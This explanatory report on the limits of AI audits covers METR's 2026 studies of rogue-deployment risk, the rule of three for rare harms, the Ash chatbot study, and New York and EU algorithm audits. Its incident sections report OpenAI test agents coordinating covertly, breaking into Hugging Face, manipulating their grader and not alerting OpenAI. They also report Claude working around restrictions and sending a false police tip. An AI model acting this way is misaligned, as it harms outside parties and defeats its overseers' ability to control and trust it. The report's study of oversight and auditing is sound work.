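From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR studied AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself. Each company provided its most capable internal model, with raw chains of thought, and private information about how it used and monitored AI, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

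METR assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months.

The companies had no right of approval over the joint report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave the project without readers knowing. METR also avoided direct comparisons between the companies. To preserve its working relationships with them, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. The report is therefore more useful for understanding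 the industry than for judging which company was most careless.

METR then spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined staff surveys, computing data and the performance of released and unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

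Those estimates are uncertain. The acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Readers also cannot check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what is missing but have to trust METR's reading of it.

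### Harms that surfaced by other routes

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal safety test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages as they tried to score well on the test. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agents often recognised that attacking a real company was unrelated to their assignment, but most carried on. Of roughly 1,200 agents, a handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none did.

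OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate afterwards: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they had to examine the agents' messages and files as well as 1,300 transcripts of raw reasoning. This was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. They do not believe that agent deceived them, but they cannot confirm this.

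Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They learned, for example, that the agents kept coordinating after finding the test answers, and began studying and manipulating the system that would score them. But the investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI has said that its staff saw agents taking unexpected actions and breaking out of test environments as early as May. Because the investigators spent their six days on the attack itself, they could not establish why those earlier signs had not led OpenAI to prevent it.

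Anthropic disclosed a different set of failures on 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

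In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The harm was small compared with the break-in at Hugging Face, but the delay shows that an AI company can fail for weeks to notice what its model has done to an outsider.

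### Could an outside review have caught them?

A standard test before release would probably have missed both failures. They occurred inside the companies, during tests or internal work that an evaluator who is given only the finished model does not see. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is dated 26 June, the first day of the period that the Hugging Face investigators later examined, but testing one model does not show an evaluator what agents are doing elsewhere in the company. Apollo Research argues for embedded evaluators partly for this reason.

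METR's study of the four companies came closer, warning on evidence from February and March that agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations. But it warned of a possibility rather than detecting an actual operation. METR tentatively planned its next such study for late 2026, so the programme had no newer evidence on OpenAI when the signs appeared in May. A reviewer with a continuing right to see incident records could have asked about those signs two months before the attack. OpenAI might still have judged the risk acceptable, but someone outside the company would have known about it.

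The false police tip would have been harder to find. METR was already working with Anthropic in August, before the company had reported the tip, but was studying the speed of AI research. Even a reviewer looking for unintended actions could have missed a single bad one by reading only a random sample of records. For example, if one session in 100,000 contained such an action, a reviewer who read 1,000 random sessions would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. A search of every message that a model sent to an outside organisation would have been much more likely to find the tip, but the reviewer would have needed complete records and a reason to look there.

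AI companies have since begun to give reviewers more of this access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and by mid-October six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave them company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions but can require some redactions. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

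OpenAI's assessors have narrower assignments, but some are directly relevant to the July failure. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. Apollo Research will check, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use. If Apollo had been doing this in May, it would have had good reason to ask about agents that were breaking out of test environments.

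It might not have heard about them, however. NPR reports that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

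Access to staff is important because early warnings often start as a colleague's remark about something odd. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents but no access to staff can get nothing done (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

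## What can an audit not establish?

An auditor who could read every record at an AI company and talk to every employee would still find some claims hard to support. Claims about rare harms are among the hardest. A test with no failures suggests that failures are uncommon, but how uncommon depends on the number of trials. Showing that the worst harms are rare enough would take an impractically large number of trials.

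### The arithmetic of rare harms

Suppose the companionship chatbot misses a fraction p of the crises it meets. The chance that it handles n independent crisis conversations without a miss is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were higher than about 3/n, that chance would be below 5 percent, the usual statistical threshold for a surprising result. An auditor who sees no misses in 1,000 crisis conversations can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true miss rate is no higher than about 3 in 1,000.

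James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to tests of AI models. The largest of the eight public test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 questions, which is enough to check some limits but far too few for others.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Chance that a system failing at this rate passes 2,100 trials without a failure |
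|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Almost none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 81% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 98% |

To support a limit of 1 in 10,000, an auditor needs about 30,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 47,000.

For common harms, an auditor needs only 299 conversations without a miss to be 95 percent confident that a chatbot's true miss rate is below 1 percent. Because test results vary by chance, the auditor can accept at most 4 misses in 1,000 conversations for the same confidence. A chatbot that misses 9 in 997 meets a 1 percent limit on the test, but its true rate could be as high as 1.6 percent.

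These figures assume that the trials are independent, but in practice they often aren't. Test writers tend to produce many variants of each scenario, and a chatbot that handles one variant well will probably handle the others well too. Kaur calculates that if each scenario has 25 variants and the results within a scenario are even slightly correlated (a coefficient of 0.1), the effective sample size is only about 29 percent of the actual number of conversations. A test with 30,000 conversations would then provide less information than 9,000 independent ones.

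A reported failure rate also depends on whether testers count prompts or responses. In 2023 Anthropic reported that Claude 2 had given a response worse than a standard refusal to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers cannot work out the failure rate per response, which is what users experience. Testers who sample only one response can misjudge a prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) finds that, for a small Llama model, the verdict on a single response differs from the majority verdict on 20 responses to the same prompt for about 7.5 percent of prompts.

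Catastrophic harms may be too rare for this method. Kaur treats 100,000 trials as the practical maximum. If a harm occurs less than about once in 70,000 trials, even 100,000 trials without the harm are weak evidence that a company has halved the rate, because they shift the odds by less than a factor of two. Nobody knows whether help with a biological weapon, for example, is that rare, but existing evidence does not rule it out.

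A skilled search can give stronger evidence of safety than a long list of prompts. Kaur imagines an expert campaign that succeeds 90 percent of the time against a dangerous model and 10 percent of the time against a safe one. One failed campaign would be as strong evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 prompts that produce no harm, when the harm being tested for occurs once in 1,000 prompts. The percentages are invented, and auditors can learn the real ones only by trying the campaign on a model they know is dangerous. AI companies routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether a campaign failed because the model was safe or because the testers were poor.

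### A study of 20,000 real conversations

An auditor can also look at what happened to real users. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the other two are at Northwestern University and New York University. The study was therefore not a third-party audit, but the paper gives enough detail for outsiders to interpret its numbers.

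Ash has two safeguards. The conversational model is supposed to offer crisis resources, such as the American 988 hotline, when a user is at risk. A separate classifier scans the user's messages and displays a banner with similar resources if it detects a risk. Stamatis and colleagues took 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had consented. They used a language model to check every conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinical psychologists then read the conversations that this model had flagged but the classifier had missed.

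In the September batch, the language model flagged 576 conversations, 300 of which the classifier had caught. The psychologists read the other 276 and found a real risk in 45. Ash had offered crisis resources in 42 of those and missed three. In the December batch, the psychologists read 68 conversations and found a real risk in 35. Ash had offered resources in all of those.

All three misses concerned self-harm, not suicide. One user's final message was only the letters "SH." Another user had promised Ash that they would contact someone, but Ash gave no hotline number. In the third conversation, Ash calmed an urge to self-harm without mentioning crisis resources.

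Three misses in 20,000 conversations is 0.015 percent. The true rate could be higher, because the psychologists never saw the 19,200 conversations that the language model did not flag. If a user hinted at self-harm so indirectly that the language model and both safeguards missed it, nobody counted the failure. Stamatis and colleagues therefore call their estimate a lower bound. The clean result in December is not evidence of improvement, because they changed the filter between batches. One flag in four readings sent a conversation for review in September, but three were needed in December.

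They also report a failure rate of 0.38 percent, which is the three misses divided by all 800 flagged conversations. But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of the conversations they read. A worried parent would want to know the miss rate among the conversations that did involve a risk. Even if all 456 conversations that the classifier caught were real cases, only 536 of the flagged conversations involved a risk, so that rate was at least 0.56 percent. This is still low, but it is about one and a half times the published figure.

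By the rule of three, even a perfect search that found no missed suicide risk in 20,000 conversations could also rule out only rates above about 1 in 6,700. For self-harm, three misses are compatible with a true rate as high as 1 in 2,600. The study therefore could not support a limit of 1 in 10,000 for either risk.

Reading some unflagged conversations would have helped only somewhat. If the psychologists had read 3,000 of them at random and found no misses, there could still have been as many as 19 among the 19,200. They would have had to read almost ten times as many conversations as they did, and there could still have been several times as many misses as they found.

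### Does the test measure the harm?

Stamatis and colleagues also ran four published tests on Ash, and concluded that it failed far more often on the tests than in real use. The two results are not directly comparable, because the tests were run on the conversational model alone, without the classifier that protects real users. The test questions also dealt almost entirely with dangerous subjects, while most real conversations did not.

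One of the tests did not clearly measure failure. It consists of 30 questions about suicide and records how often a chatbot answers directly. Ash did so 11 percent of the time, and the paper's abstract lists this among the rates of enabling or harmful content. But the questions include which American state has the highest suicide rate and what advice the chatbot has for someone with suicidal thoughts. A direct answer to either could be harmless or even helpful. On the 11 questions that clinicians rated most dangerous, Ash almost never answered directly.

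A test has construct validity if it measures what its users think it measures. An auditor can count direct answers without a mistake and still learn little about harm. Counting hotline numbers has the opposite weakness, because it can record a failure where a clinician might judge that the conversation went well. In the third of the missed cases, the user later left a comment thanking Ash and saying that the urge to self-harm had gone away, but a criterion that requires a crisis line still counts the conversation as a failure. Stamatis and colleagues argue that looking only for hotline text can mislead, and describe the three misses as edge cases. They have a point, but Slingshot AI benefits from a lenient reading, which is a good reason to have someone else decide.

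A test should also resemble real use, a property researchers call ecological validity. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 messages from real users. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. The real messages came from ordinary users, so the prompts may still be a fair imitation of what attackers write. But unless an auditor has some reason to think so, a test that finds no failures places no upper bound on the failure rate in real use, because the failures could all occur in conversations unlike any in the test.

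Recent models also often detect when they are being tested, as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios, so their behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they behave in real use.

### Four errors of scope

An auditor can be right about everything they examined and still give readers a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", which means treating one part of a company as if it showed the risk of the whole. They describe four ways this happens.

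The auditor may examine only the best-behaved system. An AI company usually runs many versions of its models, including previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Suppose an auditor finds that the company's companionship chatbot handles crises well, but the company has also licensed the model to a games studio that switched off the crisis filter. A headline saying that the company handles crises well would be false, even though the finding about the chatbot is true.

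A company can change a chatbot's settings after the audit, even if it keeps the same model. Loosening a filter or sending some users to a cheaper model, for example, could make the chatbot's miss rate differ from the one the auditor measured. The audit's result may also not apply to the live service if the auditor tested a trial copy that did not match it.

A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. Suppose a chatbot responds well to every sign of distress it sees, and a memory feature writes accurate short summaries of past conversations. If a summary leaves out that the user has given away their dog, the chatbot will not connect this with the user's goodbye the following week, and may miss a suicide risk. Testing either part alone would not reveal this problem.

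Combining parts can also make a system safer than tests of one part would suggest. Ash's classifier missed 80 conversations that involved a real risk, but the conversational model offered help in 77 of them. An audit of the classifier alone would have made Ash look much less safe than it was. Methods for auditing combined systems are still at an early stage. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the research, found that more than 66 percent of the audits it covered were concepts or proposals, and that most had no external, independent auditor.

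Finally, an audit that tests only a company's public service cannot establish whether its secrets are well protected. A public chatbot might have strong passwords, usage limits and monitoring for abuse while the model's weights sit on a poorly protected internal server. The greater danger is that a thief could copy the weights and run the model without any of the public safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

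Auditing the whole company, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, is the right way to fix all four errors. But it is expensive, and a narrow audit is still useful if the auditors state the conditions under which its findings apply more widely. For the chatbot, they might write that their conclusion holds only for the public app, and only while the crisis filter is on and every user gets the same model. A reader could then ask the company whether those conditions still hold.

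### Error and deception

Auditors are much better at finding mistakes than lies. A careless company leaves evidence, such as a missing signature or a test result that doesn't match the published figure, but a dishonest company can remove such evidence and usually knows where the auditor will look. An audit at AAL-2, the second of four assurance levels, could miss a training run or an entire system that the company has kept secret. Even at the highest level, an auditor cannot rule out a method of cheating that nobody has thought of.

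Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated one kind of cheating. They trained 1,500 small models to sort inputs into two classes. A simulated developer answered the auditor's query honestly in half of the trials and, in the other half, reported the model's answer to a different but similar input. The auditor used a separate program to try to detect the false answers.

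When this program saw only the final answers, it did no better than guessing, however many queries the auditor made or however much computing power the program had. The model could plausibly have given each false answer itself, so nothing in the answers revealed the switch. When the program could see the model's raw scores and internal activations, it averaged about 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These figures will not carry over to commercial chatbots, which are far larger than the models tested, but an auditor who receives only answers that the company passes on will still have to trust that they are genuine.

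In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained programs to detect lies told by four open-weight language models. The programs scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds, and on one kind they did roughly no better than guessing. Even if a lie detector works well in the laboratory, it therefore gives an auditor weak grounds for saying that a model does not deceive its users in ways the detector was not trained on.

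A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a log since it was signed, but not that the log was complete at the time. A company could delete awkward entries before signing the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) therefore treats completeness as a separate condition from integrity. It also proposes that both sides agree on the scope of the claim, the rule for deciding it and the records needed before the check begins. An auditor who lacks those records would call the claim undecidable. Nobody has yet tested this method, but the "undecidable" verdict is useful because, without it, an auditor may feel pressure to report that no violation was found, which most readers will take as good news.

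Much of the public believes that a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but auditors promise less than that. Brundage and colleagues note that this "expectations gap" persists even after the reforms that followed scandals such as Enron.

The gap could easily be wider for AI because, as Krywko points out, there is no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. A parent who reads that independent auditors approved a chatbot's handling of crises may conclude that it is safe for a suicidal teenager. The auditors may have meant only that they found no serious problems in three weeks of tests on one version. Stating the assurance level in the report helps its readers, but most users will see only the company's announcement.

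### How auditors can learn more

Continuous monitoring gives an auditor far more trials than any test. If 50,000 people in crisis talk to the chatbot each month, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 produces about five failures a month, or 60 a year. That is enough to estimate the rate, as long as someone recognises the failures. The study of Ash shows how hard this is, because the psychologists saw only the conversations that an automated reader selected. Automated monitoring may also become less reliable, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

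Auditors disagree about how much they can learn from real use. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors cannot trust test environments alone and need to sample a model's behaviour when it has no sign that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that sampling random interactions does not let anyone anticipate new problems. Each is right about a different kind of harm. A sample of real conversations is the best evidence available on missed crises, because they happen regularly, but an audit meant to prevent a catastrophe cannot wait for the first case.

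Deeper access helps most when auditors are testing for deception. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, a lie detector with access to one of the model's internal layers scored 0.92 after training on 100 conversations. Without that access, it scored 0.90 after training on 3,000. But when they measured whether a model treated two groups of people differently, deeper access added little, and more queries and computing power helped much more. An auditor checking a hiring tool for discrimination may therefore do better to ask for more queries than for access to the weights.

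Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. They do not give a failure rate by themselves, because the auditor also needs to know how often people used the system without harm. Incidents can also go unreported. California requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues note that the definition is narrow and that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet it. Outside investigators of the break-in had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

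Audit findings can go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues propose expiry conditions. There is a precedent in aviation, where an approved organisation has to apply to amend its approval if it changes in a way that breaks the requirements. Such conditions work only if someone notices the change, which is another reason to monitor the live system.

None of these measures can show by sampling that a very rare catastrophe will not occur. Kaur suggests that when a harm may be too rare to test for, the company should declare that clean results cannot certify the system and state what other evidence it relies on. This evidence might show that the model lacks a skill the harm requires, or that its safeguards withstood a campaign of attacks that had worked against a model known to be dangerous. An auditor can check such evidence, though the conclusion will rest more on judgment than on a count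 of test results.

### Which claims an audit can support

The table assumes a competent auditor with good access to the chatbot company.

| Claim | Can an audit support it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot missed 30 of 1,000 test conversations | Well | Another examiner can repeat the count, which applies only to that version and that test |
| The last six releases each passed the crisis test | Well | The auditor can compare test results with release records, if the records are complete |
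| The chatbot misses fewer than 1 percent of crises like those in the test | Well | 299 independent conversations without a miss are enough |
| The chatbot misses fewer than 1 percent of crises in real use | Partly | The auditor needs a random sample that includes conversations no filter flagged |
| The chatbot misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 crises | Partly | This takes about 30,000 independent conversations without a miss, and clinicians to judge them |
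| The model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon | Partly | The auditor can rule out only the methods that the testers tried |
| The company as a whole manages its risks well | Partly | The auditor has to see internal systems, security and decisions as well as the public product |
| The company has not deceived the auditor | Partly at the higher assurance levels, barely at the lowest | A short audit relies on the company's own statements |
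| The next version will be as safe as this one | Not at all | The findings apply to the version and settings that the auditor examined |
| A one-in-a-million failure will not happen | Not at all | Even 3 million clean trials would show only that the rate is probably below one in a million |
| A miss rate of 1 percent is acceptable | Not at all | This is a judgment about how much harm to tolerate, which no measurement can settle |

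## What happened when audits of algorithms became compulsory?

New York City and the European Union have required audits of algorithms for long enough to produce results. Since July 2023, employers in the city have had to commission a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools. Few have published one, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the others are breaking the law. The largest online platforms in the EU have published yearly audits since late 2024. Nearly all the first reports were negative, but many of the legal duties are so vague that it is hard to know how much a failure matters.

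### An audit with no passing score

New York's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates for a job or promotion, if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. Employers that use such software must have it independently audited every year, post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates they use it. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

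The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, including combined groups such as Black women. Suppose the tool advances 40 percent of white applicants, the highest rate for any group, and 30 percent of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75.

That is below the four-fifths mark in US employment guidelines. Federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80 percent of the highest group's. The mark is a rule of thumb, not a legal test of discrimination. An employer can sometimes justify a lower ratio, and can still be sued over a higher one. Federal enforcement has weakened since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes alone. The order did not repeal the underlying statute, so applicants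 could still sue.

The city's law sets no passing score. It does not itself stop an employer from using a tool with a ratio of 0.4, provided that the employer publishes the number. The idea was that applicants would avoid employers with biased tools and employers would then buy fairer ones.

But publishing a poor ratio also gives evidence to an applicant's lawyer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum fine for ignoring the city's law at $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost much more, so an employer with a bad result may save money by breaking the law.

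### Why nobody can count the offenders

Wright and colleagues asked 155 students at Cornell University to look for the audits as a job applicant would. In October and November 2023, the students searched for information from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

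These figures do not show that the other 95 percent were breaking the law. An employer without a published audit might not use a hiring tool, might have decided that the law does not cover its tool, might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have received a bad result and hidden it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders find no evidence of compliance but cannot tell whether the employer had to comply.

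The problem comes from the definition of "substantially assist". Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. If an employer bases 60 percent of its decision on a tool's score and 40 percent on an interview, the law covers the tool. It would not cover the same tool if the employer reversed the weights, even though the tool might put the same applicants at a disadvantage. Only the employer knows the weights, and applicants have no formal way to challenge its decision that it is exempt. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

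The students searched less than five months after the law took effect and mostly sampled employers that recruit Cornell graduates. But Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) also found few audits in a longer search. For *Auditing the Audits*, they spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports. They could link only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies to an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to manage applications. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap suggests non-compliance but does not measure it.

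### What the published audits are worth

Wright and colleagues found only 9 impact ratios below 0.8 among the 386 they examined, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of the 116 audits they collected. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, about 30 each, so even a few low ratios can affect a large share of reports. Gerchick and colleagues also had another year of audits.

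Published audit results are probably more favorable than unpublished ones. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts and practitioners working under the law. According to *Null Compliance*, some auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below four-fifths. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered, then declined to post the results. Wright and colleagues also knew of an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. They could not establish why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

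Even when an employer publishes a ratio, readers may learn little about that employer from it. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an audit can include few or none of the employer's own applicants. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools, and Gerchick and colleagues thought these audits likely contained results from the same underlying analyses. If Pfizer, for example, set a much stricter cut-off than the others, a reader could not see the effect.

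If there are too few real applicants for a meaningful test, the auditor may use test data instead, as about 16 percent of the reports did. In some audits, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, which will usually give similar results for every group, whatever the real tool does. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

The required measure can also miss discrimination by tools that score applicants. The auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 480 divided by 520, or 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants, and 125 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 75 divided by 125, or 0.6. The employer can publish the ratio based on the median without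 calculating the one for interviews.

Missing data adds to the uncertainty. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Suppose a tool advances 40 of 100 applicants known to be Black, and the highest rate for any group is also 40 percent, so the published ratio is 1. If another 50 applicants did not state their race, and all were Black and were rejected, the true rate for Black applicants would be 40 out of 150, or about 27 percent, and the ratio would be 0.67.

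Gerchick and colleagues repeated this kind of calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. Under the most pessimistic assumption, 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. That assumption is extreme, because the missing applicants cannot all belong to every group at once. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure fell to 28 percent, which is still high enough to make a published ratio just above 0.8 weak evidence of fairness.

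### The auditors' own account

Auditors told Groves and colleagues they often struggled to get the data they needed. Most employers rent their hiring tools from vendors, who usually hold the data, but the law places duties only on employers. One auditor said getting vendors to cooperate was among the biggest obstacles and required being "kind of aggressive". Others said non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors had kept them from getting data.

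The city gave little guidance on how to choose a sample. One auditor said someone acting in bad faith could easily select applicants who made a tool look excellent. The rules forbid auditors from guessing applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said some auditors inferred them from names. One client had no data on gender and assumed half its applicants were women because women make up half the country's population.

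Auditors also disagreed about who counts as independent. Some advised the companies they audited on how to improve, while others thought an auditor should only give a verdict. Some employers had another department audit the tool and called that independent. This arrangement would fail the test of independence that Lam and colleagues proposed for AI audits, because the auditor works for the company.

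The law still had some good effects. One auditor said audits had made clients think about how they use AI and write down how their systems work. One employer told Wright and colleagues it had stopped using automated tools to fill jobs in New York. Nobody has to publish the same figures for human recruiters, so it is unknown whether this made the employer's hiring fairer.

### The city's enforcement

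The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and has relied mainly on complaints. Applicants seldom know whether a tool has scored them or how much weight the employer gave the score, so few have grounds to complain.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

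The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including weak data and doubts about auditors' independence. Department staff had not followed their own formal procedure or consulted the city's technology office.

All 32 companies had published an audit, which made them easy to find. Employers that had published nothing were harder to find, so the Comptroller's staff searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies the law might cover. Wright and colleagues had understood that the department could not investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that it could do so.

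The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for offenders before receiving complaints, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is a poor argument, because an agency that relies on complaints will collect little evidence when people do not know they have been scored.

Enforcement may now become stricter. The department has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), he has made algorithmic decisions one of his early priorities. The law firm advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools now.

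### Yearly audits of Europe's largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act makes it much clearer who needs an audit. The European Commission publicly designates platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each of these services must pay an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether it has met its duties. These range from specific duties, such as explaining to users why the service removed their posts, to broad ones, such as reducing "systemic risks" to elections, children or mental health.

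The auditor must provide reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels accountants use. For each duty, the auditor must reach a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". "Positive with comments" means the service complied but the auditor has remarks or suggests improvements. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor has to recommend specific fixes and a timetable. The company then has a month to write an "audit implementation report" setting out what it will do. It can reject a recommendation, but must explain why and describe any alternative measures. It later publishes this report along with the audit, as Google (2025) did in a non-confidential version. New York's law does not require an employer with a poor impact ratio to respond in this way.

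In the first round, published in late 2024, 18 of the 19 services received a negative report, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. This suggests that auditors were willing to criticise the companies that paid them. But one failed duty is enough for a negative report, so the count does not distinguish platforms with one minor fault from those with many serious ones.

The second round, published in late November 2025, covered 23 services. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) reports that duties on content moderation received the most negative opinions, while regulators were concentrating on systemic risks. Auditors may find more faults in content moderation partly because those duties are easier to test. An auditor can sample 500 removed posts and count how many users received an explanation. The duty on systemic risks requires "reasonable,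 proportionate and effective" measures, and no similar count would show whether a platform has done enough to protect teenagers' mental health.

The auditor needs a more precise criterion, and sometimes the platform supplies it. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reports that some audits disclosed compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves. Disclosure lets readers judge whether a benchmark is too easy, but a positive audit opinion still shows only that the platform met a standard it chose.

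### When the auditor and the regulator looked at the same platform

The first auditor of the social network X, FTI Consulting, was more critical than most, and some of its unfavourable findings concerned duties that the Commission was already investigating. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for the misleading design of its paid "verified" badge, faults in its public archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers who wanted data.

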